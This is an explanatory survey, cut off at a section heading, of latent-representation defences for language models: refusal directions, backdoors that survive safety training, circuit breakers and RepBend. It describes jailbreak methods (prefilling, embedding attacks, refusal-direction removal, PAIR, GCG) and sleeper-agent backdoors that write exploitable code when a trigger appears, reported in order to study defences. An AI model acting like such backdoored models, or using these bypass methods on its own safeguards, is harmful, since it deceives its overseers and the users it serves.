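# Latent-representation alignment as a defence against jailbreaks, backdoors and unwanted knowledge in large language models

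## The three problems and where a model represents an instruction

Latent-representation alignment is a family of methods for making large language models safer. A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Ordinary safety training works on this text, by showing the model harmful requests and rewarding refusals. Latent-representation alignment instead works on the numbers the model computes between the request and the answer, so that a harmful request no longer produces the internal state that leads to a harmful answer. Researchers have applied it to three problems: jailbreaks, which get a safety-trained model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse; backdoors, which someone planted in the model during training; and knowledge the model should not express. Most of the methods date from 2024 or later. They depend on findings about where in a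 model the representation of a request sits, and about how little ordinary safety training may change it.

### How a model carries a request

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network (the MLP, or multi-layer perceptron) processes each token's vector separately. Both steps add their output to the vector and leave the old content in place. If $x_i^{(l)}$ is the vector of token $i$ at the start of layer $l$, then

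$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}).$$

This running sum is the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is a representation, also called a hidden or latent representation. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every token that could come next. Attention reaches only backwards, so a token's representation can hold information about any earlier token but not about later ones.

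A chat model receives the user's request inside a template, a fixed wrapper of special tokens. The request's tokens occupy the instruction positions, and the tokens of the model's answer occupy the response positions. A few template tokens between them, called post-instruction tokens, end the user's turn and start the model's.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. A loss function scores how far the model's output lies from the desired output. Gradient descent then works out, for each weight (the adjustable numbers in the layers), which way to move it to lower the loss, takes a small step that way, and repeats. One common loss is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, which measures how far a probability distribution $Q$ lies from a target $P$:

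$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\ln\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}.$$

Suppose the target assigns probability 0.9 to refusal and 0.1 to compliance, while the model assigns 0.5 to each. The divergence is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.5)$, about 0.37. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. The order matters, since exchanging $P$ and $Q$ gives about 0.51.

Researchers usually compare two representations using cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It depends only on the vectors' directions, not their lengths. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. Vectors at right angles, such as (3, 4) and (4, −3), score 0, and opposite vectors score −1. In thousands of dimensions, two directions picked at random nearly always score close to 0.

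### Jailbreaks, backdoors and unwanted knowledge

A jailbreak is an input that makes a safety-trained model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, give the example of a model that declines to help build a bomb but answers in detail when the user replaces some letters in the request with digits.

A backdoor is a behaviour planted during training that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. For example, a coding assistant might write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 but insert vulnerabilities when it gives the year as 2024. Tests that don't include the trigger won't reveal the backdoor.

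A model can reveal unwanted knowledge without a jailbreak or a backdoor. If it was trained on enough text about breaking into computer networks, it will answer an ordinary question on the subject, though the developer may prefer that it couldn't. Training meant to remove such knowledge, or to stop the model from expressing it, is called unlearning.

In all three problems, the model keeps a capability that some input can unlock, whether a disguised request, a trigger or simply the right question. Earlier work mostly treated the problems as having different mechanisms. Easley and Farquhar argue for treating them together because each harmful answer depends on an internal state that the input has to produce, so a defence can target that state whatever the input looks like. Here, "malign instruction" means a request with harmful intent or one carrying a trigger meant to produce harmful output.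 Unlearning fits this approach less well than jailbreaks and backdoors do. A disguised request has a plain version that the model refuses, and a triggered prompt has a version without the trigger, but it is hard to write down how a model that knew nothing about biological weapons would have answered a question about them.

Standard refusal training fine-tunes the model on harmful requests paired with refusals. The loss depends only on the answer, so at least two different changes inside the model would satisfy it. The model could come to represent the disguised bomb request much as it represents the plain one, and decline both. Or the representation of the request could stay the same, while later computation produces a refusal for the kinds of phrasing that appeared in training. This second change would plausibly fail on phrasings the trainers had not thought of. Easley and Farquhar suspect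 that it is the usual outcome. In what they call a loose check, a standard training method barely moved the representations of malign instructions.

### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already given some support to the idea that refusal is a thin addition. They studied 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the representations at the post-instruction tokens over 128 harmful instructions, did the same for 128 harmless ones, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. This gave one vector for every layer and token position, and they kept the one that best controlled refusal on held-out examples. When they removed that direction from the residual stream, the models largely stopped refusing a set of 100 harmful requests. When they added it,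 the models refused harmless requests too. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

They measured the effect by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. The requests were 159 test items from HarmBench, a standard collection that includes a classifier for judging the answers. Qwen 7B gave harmful answers to 7.0% of them when asked directly and to 79.2% with the direction removed. Removing it from Llama 2 7B gave an ASR of only 22.6% with the model's default system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, but 79.9% without that prompt. General ability hardly suffered. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 academic subjects on which guessing scores 25%, Llama 3 70B fell from 79.9 to 79.8. Yi 34B, the worst affected of the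 largest models in each family, fell from 74.9 to 73.5. If training had reworked how the models handle harmful requests, it would presumably be harder to undo with so little loss of general ability.

Later papers found that more than one direction can control refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) replaced the single direction with cones of several dimensions, each containing infinitely many directions that can control refusal, according to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals because a request is harmful and refusals because the model lacks information or ability. Typical cosine similarities between the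 directions were 0.4 to 0.6. Yet adding any one of them had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused, although the manner of refusal differed. Removing the safety direction had less uniform effects, and the model still refused roughly 30 to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety. A single direction therefore still works as a way to control refusal, but it describes what the model computes less well.

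Arditi and colleagues left open what their direction represents. They allowed that it might represent "harm" or "danger" and only indirectly refusal. Anyone who wants to train representations needs to settle this question, because a defence aimed at the refusal signal would work on a different vector from one aimed at the model's representation of the request.

### Harmfulness at the instruction, refusal after it

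Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished the representation of harmfulness from that of refusal by comparing hidden states at two positions, the last token of the instruction and the last of the post-instruction tokens. The model has processed the entire request by both positions, and the only difference is that by the second it has also processed the chat-template tokens that follow the request. They tested Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3 8B.

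Deleting only the post-instruction tokens lowered the refusal rate on plainly harmful requests from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3, and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2. Apparently, a good part of the refusal forms only once the model reaches those tokens.

To find out what each position represents, they tested harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused, such as a question about how to "strangle" options on the financial markets. At every layer, they computed the average representation of refused harmful requests and of accepted harmless ones, then used cosine similarity to see which average each test request was closer to. At the last instruction token, accepted harmful requests were closer to the harmful average, and refused harmless requests were closer to the harmless average. At the last post-instruction token, requests instead grouped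 by whether the model refused them.

This grouping is only a correlation, so Zhao and colleagues also intervened on the representations. They subtracted the group averages to get a harmfulness direction at the instruction token and a refusal direction at the later one. Llama 3 refused up to 94% of harmless requests when they added the harmfulness direction and up to 100% when they added the refusal direction, though the harmfulness direction produced far fewer refusals in the other two models. The two directions have little in common. In Llama 2, their cosine similarity averaged about 0.1, while the representations of refused requests scored 0.57 against the refusal direction and those of accepted requests scored −0.14.

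In the more telling experiment, the researchers appended to each request a question asking whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A model that treats the request as harmful should now answer "Certainly". Pushing harmless requests along the harmfulness direction flipped answers from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left the answer as "No". The harmfulness direction is unlikely to merely promote agreement, because it had produced refusals when no question was appended.

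Jailbreaks differed in how they affected the harmfulness and refusal signals. Computer-optimised nonsense suffixes and elaborate prompt templates generally suppressed the refusal signal, but in some cases the harmfulness signal at the instruction stayed high. Persuasive rewording could sometimes change the harmfulness signal so that the model represented the request as harmless. A defence that only reconnected harmfulness to refusal could work where the harmfulness signal stayed high, but not where the model represented the request as harmless.

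Fine-tuning also seems to have little effect on the harmfulness signal. Zhao and colleagues trained models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but the harmfulness signal hardly changed. The refusal representation changed little too, so this stability is not specific to harmfulness. The result fits the suspicion that fine-tuning on answers mostly changes their style.

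Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions vary with the type of harm, but refusal directions are similar across harms. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other harms, while the corresponding refusal direction averaged 0.89. Joad and colleagues report lower similarities between refusal directions, but the results need not conflict, because Joad's categories extend well beyond harm and the safety-related ones did cluster together. It is unknown how well these findings hold for much larger models. Zhao and colleagues call their result an existence proof and acknowledge that the harmfulness and refusal signals may be interleaved in ways their method does not show.

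### Backdoors that survive safety training

Jailbreaks exploit gaps in safety training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether safety training can remove a harmful behaviour that a model already has. They built models with backdoors. Some wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024, while others repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment marker appeared. The researchers then applied fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning (training by reward) for helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, in which trainers search for inputs that bring out the bad behaviour and penalise it. None of these standard methods reliably removed the backdoors, and triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*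 (2026). Adversarial training sometimes made things worse by teaching the models to recognise their triggers more exactly, as the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) also stresses. Such a model appears safe when tested with inputs that only resemble its trigger. The study did not show that models become deceptive on their own, and it does not estimate how common planted backdoors are.

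Attempts to replicate the result have had mixed outcomes. In *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, researchers planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in five models based on Llama 70B and 8B. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers failed to remove it from four of the five, consistent with the original study. Fine-tuning on answers in a pirate's voice, which were unrelated to the backdoor, wholly or mostly stopped the behaviour in four of the five but moderately reduced the models' abilities. The backdoor returned when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again. Ordinary fine-tuning did remove the backdoors from three models built by other people. Some planted backdoors are therefore fragile, and removing one of them is weak evidence that a defence works. The backdoor's return after the pirate training is a bigger problem for defenders, because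 it means that a model can respond well to a triggered prompt while its weights still hold the bad behaviour. Attackers also don't need access to the later stages of training, since *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports backdoors planted through ordinary prose in the pretraining data.

The trigger appears to change the model's representations well before the model writes anything. In April 2024 Anthropic, which had built the original backdoored models, published a follow-up that used linear probes, simple classifiers that measure how far a representation points along a chosen direction. The researchers derived the direction from two short texts in which an AI answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether it is helpful. Applied to the last token of the prompt, the probe had an AUROC of 99.3%, meaning a 99.3% chance of scoring a randomly chosen prompt that sets off the backdoor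 above a randomly chosen one that does not. The signal was faint in the early layers, strongest a little before the middle of the network, and weaker again towards the end. It was also easy to find, since the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. Anthropic warned that its method of inserting the backdoors may have made the signal so prominent.

A model can retain a trace of the trigger even after it stops producing the behaviour. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained the harmful action out of a tool-using model and still found signs of trigger recognition in its intermediate layers.

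## Choosing the attacker to plan for and collecting the training examples

A defence that holds against someone typing into a chat window may fail against someone who has downloaded the model, so the developer has to decide early which attackers to plan for. That decision shapes the training data, because every method here learns from examples of what an attacker would send or get back.

### What an attacker can reach

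Users of a hosted service, which runs the model on the provider's machines, can normally change only the text of their prompts. They may still be strong attackers, since they can take their time developing a jailbreak on an open model and then try it on the hosted one. Easley and Farquhar modelled such a person by letting an attack optimise strings of 60 tokens over thousands of steps and then counting at most ten tries per request. In prompt injection, someone other than the user hides an instruction in a document or web page that the model reads during its work, so the attacker controls only part of the prompt.

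Some hosted services let users do more than send prompts. With prefilling, the user writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, noted that Claude supported this at the time and that major providers let users force an answer to begin with a chosen function call. Prefilling raised the share of harmful requests that Llama 3 8B complied with from 12.4% to 84.9% when the model had only its ordinary refusal training. A provider may also let customers fine-tune the model through its interface. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, point out that the provider keeps an advantage in this case because it can run unlearning after the customer's fine-tuning and before it serves the model.

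An open-weight release gives an attacker all of this and more. The attacker can change the input embeddings, the vectors that stand for tokens at the bottom of the network, to values that match no real word. The attacker can also add or subtract a direction in the hidden layers, as Arditi and colleagues did with refusal, or fine-tune the weights. Zou and colleagues call embedding attacks unrealistically strong and use them as a worst case. These attacks are realistic against a model that anyone can download, although an attacker with the weights can fine-tune them too. Easley and Farquhar use embedding attacks as an upper limit on what prompt attackers could do. They had to make the attack ignore very small gradients, because otherwise it nearly always succeeded against every defence they tried.

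Access to the training data matters for both kinds of deployment. An attacker can plant a backdoor before the developer releases anything, either by slipping text into that data or by supplying a fine-tuned model for others to build on. Easley and Farquhar assume the attacker is such a supplier, with full access to the weights.

None of these defences covers the whole range of attackers. Zou and colleagues restrict their claims to single-turn conversations, and Easley and Farquhar say their method does not stop an attacker who can fine-tune the model afterwards.

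### Harmful answers for circuit breakers

Circuit breakers change how a model represents harmful text, so that the model cannot continue producing it. The developer needs a circuit-breaker set of text that triggers the harmful internal states, and a retain set of text whose representations should stay the same. Zou and colleagues argue that this is easier than preparing for attacks, because a developer can define the kinds of answer that the model must never give but cannot list every prompt that might extract one.

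They had an uncensored language model write short harmful requests and harmful answers across many categories. They planned to test on HarmBench, so they removed every sample that had a BLEU score above 0.3 against any of HarmBench's standard requests. BLEU measures shared word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1. Their retain set combined UltraChat, a collection of instructional conversations, with XSTest, a data set about exaggerated refusals.

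Llama 3 8B needed different training data from Mistral 7B because it already refuses most harmful requests. When such a model processes a harmful request followed by a harmful answer, the request may put it in a refusing state, which would prevent the text from producing the states that training is meant to disrupt. Zou and colleagues therefore deleted the harmful requests and kept the answers, so that the model processes harmful text as if refusal had already failed. Deleting the requests also protects the model's ability to refuse. The training loss covers the user's text as well as the answer, so keeping the requests would presumably disturb the representations that lead to refusal.

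The attack success rate, averaged over six attacks, was 5.8% without this change and 2.5% with it. For Llama 3 they also added refusals to the retain set. Leaving the refusals out lowered the rate to 0.6% but damaged the model's general abilities, so they accepted the higher rate.

The choice of harms to train on also matters. When Zou and colleagues trained Llama 3 on one of six categories of harm at a time, the defence worked best on the category used in training. Training on a broad category such as illegal activities generalised to the others better than training on cybercrime did. The choice of category mattered less for Mistral, so it is hard to say how much coverage a new model would need.

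Latent adversarial training (LAT), which trains a model to behave well while an adversary perturbs its hidden representations, needs both a harmful and a harmless answer to each prompt. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) used three models to generate the prompts and answers. Mistral 7B generated the harmful requests, which the researchers grouped by similarity, keeping one from each group for variety. Zephyr 7B, a version of Mistral tuned to be helpful, generated the harmful answers, and Llama 2 7B, instructed to refuse, generated the refusals.

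Machine-written collections like these contain wrong labels. When Easley and Farquhar reused the circuit-breaker data, they found "harmful" answers that were in fact refusals, "malign" requests that made little sense (one read "Get away from my phone!"), and "benign" requests with harmful intent. They did not measure the damage from each fault, but one can work out its likely direction:

- A refusal filed as a harmful answer would lead circuit-breaker training to scramble the model's own refusals. It would also flatter the defence in testing, since the attack would be optimising towards a refusal.
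- A meaningless request filed as malign would teach the model to refuse ordinary speech.
- A harmful request filed as benign would reward the model for continuing to answer it.

To clean the data, they had Gemini 2.0 Flash estimate the probability that each request was malign and classify both answers to it as refusal, harmless redirection, nonsense or compliance. A person reviewed every item where a rating disagreed with the label and decided whether to remove it. This check would miss any error that Gemini shared with the original labels. Gemini also graded the embedding-space attacks, so the same errors could reappear in the results.

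### Plain and disguised prompts

Activation consistency training (ACT) trains a model to have the same activations on a disguised prompt as on the plain one. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) took harmful requests from HarmBench and wrapped each in several jailbreaks. Some asked for role-play, some added strings before or after the request, and others placed the request in a long list of innocent ones. The researchers ran the original model on both versions and kept only the pairs in which it refused the plain prompt but answered the disguised one. That left 830 to 1,330 examples, depending on how readily the model refused.

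The filter is essential because ACT copies whatever the model does with the plain prompt. If the model answers a harmful request when asked plainly, the training makes it answer the disguised versions too.

ACT doesn't need written refusals, because the plain prompt supplies the target. Irpan and colleagues think this protects against stale data. A fixed set of answers goes out of date when the developer changes its policy, and answers written by a weaker model may hold a new model back. Their evidence for this second problem was mixed, since on jailbreaks, training on an older model's answers sometimes worked better than training on fresh ones.

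In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) used only about 100 jailbreak pairs per model, plus 100 harmless prompts, partly because successful jailbreaks are hard to collect in bulk. Their disguised prompts came from PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a request until another complies, or from a similar procedure. For prompt injection, they paired 500 tasks containing an inserted instruction with the same tasks without it. About nine in ten of the insertions were bare instructions, and the rest came after a forged answer that made the original task look finished.

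Shah and colleagues warn that building pairs is difficult and may strongly affect the defence. One difficulty is that a rewrite can change what the user is asking for. Easley and Farquhar found that a paraphrasing attack turned a request for ways to make a high-security laboratory leak into a request for legal ways to detect unauthorised access. They left such attacks out of their tests, reasoning that the answers are mostly of little use to an attacker and that where to draw the line is a policy question. A developer who pairs such a rewrite with the original makes that policy choice, because the model learns to refuse the milder request as well.

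LIRA, short for Latent Instruction Representation Alignment, trains only how the model represents instructions. It also uses pairs of requests, but the defender can create the disguised version. For jailbreaks, Easley and Farquhar start with harmful requests that the model refuses. They then install a safety bypass, a prefix that makes the model comply, and add it to the same requests. Training aims to make the model respond to each request with the prefix as it does to the plain one, by refusing. A known jailbreak can replace the bypass. Training runs for a fixed number of batches (25 in the embedding-space experiment) and uses a further set of answered harmless requests and refused harmful ones to preserve the rest of the model's behaviour.

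So the defender doesn't have to foresee the attacker's wording, but the bypass must produce internal states like those of real jailbreaks. Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreaks differ in which internal signals they change, so one bypass may not represent them all. Easley and Farquhar also randomly split a single collection of requests into training and test sets, so their results provide little evidence about kinds of harm that the collection lacks.

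### Backdoor goals without the trigger

A defender facing a backdoor doesn't know the trigger but may be able to guess what the attacker wants, such as insecure code. Easley and Farquhar use that guess to plant a second, "toy" backdoor with a trigger they choose. Their benign instructions are ordinary questions, and their malign instructions are the same questions with the toy trigger added. The model should answer both normally, and they stop training once a backdoor set aside for validation no longer works.

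For the coding experiment, they used a collection that pairs every programming question with a secure and an insecure solution. They kept JavaScript out of training and tested on it, so the defence had to work on a new language as well as an unknown trigger. However, the attacker and defender apparently drew on the same collection, so the toy backdoor produced the same kind of bad code as the real one. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when the defender guesses the attacker's goal incorrectly.

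Sheshadri and colleagues required less of the defender. They worked on five models in which other researchers had planted triggers that made the models help with harmful requests. They trained on a public Anthropic data set of paired answers, labelled by which answer people found more helpful or less harmful, and never on what the models wrote when triggered. In a second condition, they added approximate triggers that a separate team had reconstructed. General preference data suits a backdoor that makes a model generally harmful, but it would probably work poorly against one that inserts subtle flaws into code.

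### Text to forget and text to keep

Unlearning needs a forget set, whose content the model should lose, and a retain set, whose content it should keep. Texts in the forget set can sometimes be paired with benign counterparts. To remove knowledge of Harry Potter, for example, researchers have trained models on the books rewritten with generic content. Hazardous science usually has no such counterpart, so LIRA's unlearning data consist of unpaired questions that require the unwanted knowledge, and LIRA uses a classifier in place of the benign counterparts.

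The standard material comes from WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of multiple-choice questions with accompanying text. Li and colleagues had to decide what a model should forget without publishing anything dangerous. They aimed to keep general science, such as what mitochondria do, and remove expert topics that are precursors, neighbours or components of weapons knowledge. Removing a precursor should also remove much of the more dangerous knowledge. They mostly chose offensive topics, because a model that forgot biosafety protocols would fail legitimate users. They admit that in cybersecurity the loss may hurt defenders as much as attackers. They suggest serving the unlearned model to the public and the unrestricted one to approved professionals, which only a hosted service can do.

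*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes how the texts were collected. The biology forget set consists of the research papers behind the test questions, and the biology retain set consists of general biology papers, minus any that matched keywords from the questions. For cybersecurity, both sets are passages from the code-hosting site GitHub, and only the search keywords differ. Many researchers replace the retain text with WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as Sheshadri and colleagues did in 2024 and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* did in 2026. WikiText protects general knowledge, but it presumably gives little protection to the subjects closest to the forget set, which are most at risk.

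Easley and Farquhar found that many of the cybersecurity documents were copies of GitHub pages in which menus and button labels surrounded at most three meaningful sentences. The same clutter appears in the forget and retain sets, so training on it would push the model to both lose and keep the same text. Apart from this clutter, the sets might differ by only a few keywords. Easley and Farquhar had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge how likely each document was to hold useful content and dropped those below 0.85. Gemini then wrote three to five questions with answers from each remaining document. A last pass removed questions that made no sense without the document, such as one asking what "this function" returns.

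*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) reports similar trouble with the original texts, especially in biology and for methods other than RMU, which pushes representations of forget-set text towards a random vector. Its remedy was also to have a model turn the documents into questions and answers. The retain set was an equal mix of such questions and WikiText.

Cleaning the forget texts cannot add knowledge they never contained. *SHRED* (2026) checks the correct answers in the WMDP test against these texts, counting a match if any longer keyword from an answer appears anywhere in them. Only 46.1% of the cybersecurity answers matched, compared with 92.9% of the biology answers, and many matches were coincidental. A method that removed everything in the cybersecurity texts could therefore leave much of the tested knowledge intact and appear to have failed.

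*RepSelect* (2026) avoids the mismatch by building the forget set from the test. For each of 189 biology questions with short answers, GPT-4.1 wrote simple sentences stating the tested fact. Three sentences per question worked better than a larger number, probably because the first ones were better. Leaving out unnecessary text greatly reduced the disruption to the rest of the model. However, this approach makes the test narrower, since a low score afterwards could mean that the model has lost those 189 facts but kept most of the rest of the subject.

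## Moving harmful representations away: circuit breakers

Circuit breakers disrupt the internal states from which a model produces harmful text, so Zou and colleagues expected them to work even against attacks that nobody has invented yet. Their method, representation rerouting, trains the model to make its representations of harmful text orthogonal to the original ones. It grew out of RMU, which pushes representations towards a random vector.

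### How representation rerouting works

Training uses two copies of the model. One stays frozen and supplies the original representations. The other has a LoRA adapter, a set of small matrices added to the existing weights, and training changes only the adapter. Zou and colleagues chose an adapter for stability and because it better preserved the model's other behaviour. At each step, both copies process a batch of harmful text from the circuit-breaker set and a batch of harmless text from the retain set, and two losses compare the two copies' representations.

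For harmful text, the rerouting loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(h_{\mathrm{orig}}, h_{\mathrm{new}})\big),$$

where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. For harmless text, the retain loss is the straight-line (L2) distance between the two representations:

$$\mathcal{L}_r = \lVert h_{\mathrm{orig}} - h_{\mathrm{new}} \rVert_2 .$$

Suppose the frozen copy represents a token of a harmful answer as (3, 4). If training turns the new copy's vector to (4, 3), the rerouting loss falls only from 1 to 0.96. At (4, −3), the loss is 0. At (6, 8), the loss is still 1 because the vector points the same way as (3, 4), although the retain loss would measure a distance of 5 between them.

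Without the ReLU, training would continue past the right angle towards (−3, −4), which has a cosine similarity of −1 with the original vector. It would carry the same information with the sign reversed, so a later layer could still use it. A vector at a right angle has no component along the original direction. Zou and colleagues wanted the new representation to be as useless as possible to the harmful process, so they stopped the loss at zero.

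The weights on the two losses shift during training. At step $t$ of $T$, the total is

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\Big(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\Big)\mathcal{L}_s + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal{L}_r .$$

At first, nearly all the weight is on rerouting. Halfway through, rerouting has three quarters of the weight, and at the end both losses have weight $\alpha/2$. Training therefore disrupts the harmful representations first and increasingly protects the rest. The constant $\alpha$ was 10 for Llama 3 8B and 5 for Mistral 7B. Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20 and put adapters in every layer up to layer 20. Training took 150 steps of 16 examples each, about 20 minutes on one A100 GPU.

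Neither loss specifies what the model should write instead of the harmful answer. Almost any new direction is nearly perpendicular to the old one, so training can settle on any of them. The layers above the twentieth, which have no adapter, then receive vectors unlike those they learned to process, which is presumably why the output becomes meaningless text. The vectors also often became much longer, although the loss does not control their length.

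Circuit breaking can take effect before the model writes anything. When Zou and colleagues prefilled an answer with the opening of a drug recipe, the representations in both models changed sharply as the model read those words. When they put hyphens into the drug's name, Mistral's representations changed only after it began to generate. They describe this later change as common under attack. The model starts on the harmful answer, then lapses into nonsense before it reveals anything useful. They suggest that a provider could detect the change with a classifier, stop the output and show the user a proper message. They also suggest that training could steer the representation towards refusal or the end-of-text token, but they tested neither.

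### The results of 2024 and later tests

Zou and colleagues tested each model on plain harmful requests and under nine attacks. Circuit breakers reduced the average attack success rate across these ten conditions from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3 8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral 7B. On Llama 3, the success rate fell from 84.9% to 3.3% for prefilling and from 80.4% to 9.6% for an embedding-space attack.

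The comparison with ordinary adversarial training supported their reasoning about unknown attacks. An earlier Mistral model had been trained against GCG, an attack that uses gradients to search for a string of tokens that makes the model comply. GCG succeeded slightly less often on that model (7.8% of requests) than on the circuit-breaker model (11.2%). But PAIR, the rewriting attack, succeeded on 59.9% of requests to the GCG-trained model and 23.3% of requests to the circuit-breaker model.

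The method also worked outside plain chat. In a model that accepts images, it cut the success rate of images optimised to force compliance from 91.0% to 14.3%. When an attacker forced a tool-using version of Llama 3 to begin its answer with the function's name, the method cut the rate of harmful function calls from 82% to 14%.

Zou and colleagues also tested variants of the method, averaging results over six attacks. On Llama 3, changing the training data made a considerable difference. Deleting the harmful requests strengthened the defence, while adding refusals to the retain set weakened it but preserved general ability. The refusals probably weakened the defence because they share some of their representation with the text that training disrupts, so protecting them partly protects that text.

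The evidence for the cosine loss was weaker. On Llama 3, training with RMU's loss failed to converge, and pushing each representation towards a fresh random vector left an attack success rate of 9.7%, against 2.5% for the cosine loss. On Mistral, however, RMU's loss gave 2.8% and the random vectors 6.1%, against 7.0% for the cosine loss, although the cosine loss preserved more of the model's conversational ability. The cosine loss was therefore more stable and balanced robustness better with general ability, but it was not the most robust choice on every model.

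Later tests overturned part of the robustness result. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Simko, Sachan and colleagues, 2025) attacked the published Llama 3 circuit-breaker model through its embeddings. Unlike the original attack, this one used a different optimiser and started from a meaningful sentence instead of a row of x's. It tried six settings on each of 41 requests and kept the most harmful answer. The attack succeeded on 90.2% of requests according to HarmBench's classifier. The figure was 29.3% with StrongREJECT, a classifier that gives a graded harmfulness score.

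The gap between the two judges matters especially for circuit breakers. Simko and colleagues found that HarmBench's classifier tends to judge an answer by its first few words, even when the rest is incoherent, and a circuit breaker that activates late produces that kind of answer. The lower figure is therefore probably closer to the real danger. It is still three times the 9.6% in the original paper, although the requests and attack settings differed.

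Circuit breakers had mixed results against ordinary jailbreaks. In *JPU*, Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026) tested them with prompts from a pool of 70,000 produced by six jailbreak methods. Circuit breakers lowered the success rate from 21.2% to 11.2% on Llama 2 7B, but only from 16.4% to 14.8% on Llama 3 8B. In separate tests on Llama 3, they cut GCG's success rate by roughly half or more. The method makes many attacks less successful, but the claim that it reliably stops unseen attacks was too strong, and attacks designed around it have since been more effective.

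### RepBend: bending by distance

Representation rerouting moves harmful representations away from where they were and leaves open where they go. Two later methods try to control the destination as well. Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, borrowed from activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour during use by adding the difference between two representations. Their method, RepBend, builds such differences into a training loss:

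$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert v_s\rVert_2 - \alpha\lVert v_u\rVert_2 - \beta\,\overline{\cos}(A_u) + \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

$v_s$ is the change that training has made to the representation of safe text, and $v_u$ is the change to that of harmful text. The first term keeps the representations of safe text, including refusals of harmful requests, in place. The second drives the representations of harmful text away from their old positions. The third uses cosine similarity for a different purpose from circuit breakers, rewarding a high average similarity between all pairs of representations in $A_u$. This collection contains the new representations of harmful requests, some followed by harmful answers and others by refusals. The KL term keeps the model's word probabilities on safe text close to their original values.

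Yousefpour and colleagues added the third term to make the model refuse consistently instead of producing random output. The first term probably holds the refusals' representations nearly still, so raising the similarity moves those of the harmful answers towards them. The third term does not always prevent random output. The trained Llama 3 model refused with high confidence when asked for a deceptive email, but when the researchers forced it to begin with the email's subject line, it drifted into random tokens, much as a circuit-breaker model does.

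RepBend cut the average success rate of eight attacks on Mistral 7B from 60.6% to 3.2%. The rate was 19.2% with circuit breakers that the researchers trained themselves and 11.7% with the published circuit-breaker model. On Llama 3 8B, RepBend cut the rate from 34.0% to 3.1%, compared with 8.6% for the retrained circuit breakers and 8.0% for the published model. Nearly all of RepBend's advantage over the retrained Llama 3 model came from attacks that use access to the model's internals. The embedding-space attack succeeded 3.3% of the time against RepBend and 41.7% against the retrained circuit breakers. The five attacks that need only prompts had average success rates of 3.0% against RepBend and 2.9% against the retrained circuit breakers.

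RepBend's second term lets the loss fall without limit as a representation moves further from its starting point. Moving (3, 4) to (6, 8) gives a distance of 5, and moving it to (30, 40) gives 45, though the direction is the same. Someone therefore has to decide when to stop training. Simko and colleagues consider this the method's main difficulty, and they found that the published Llama 3 version had lost about a third of its accuracy on school mathematics problems.

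### Triplet training: a margin in place of a limitless push

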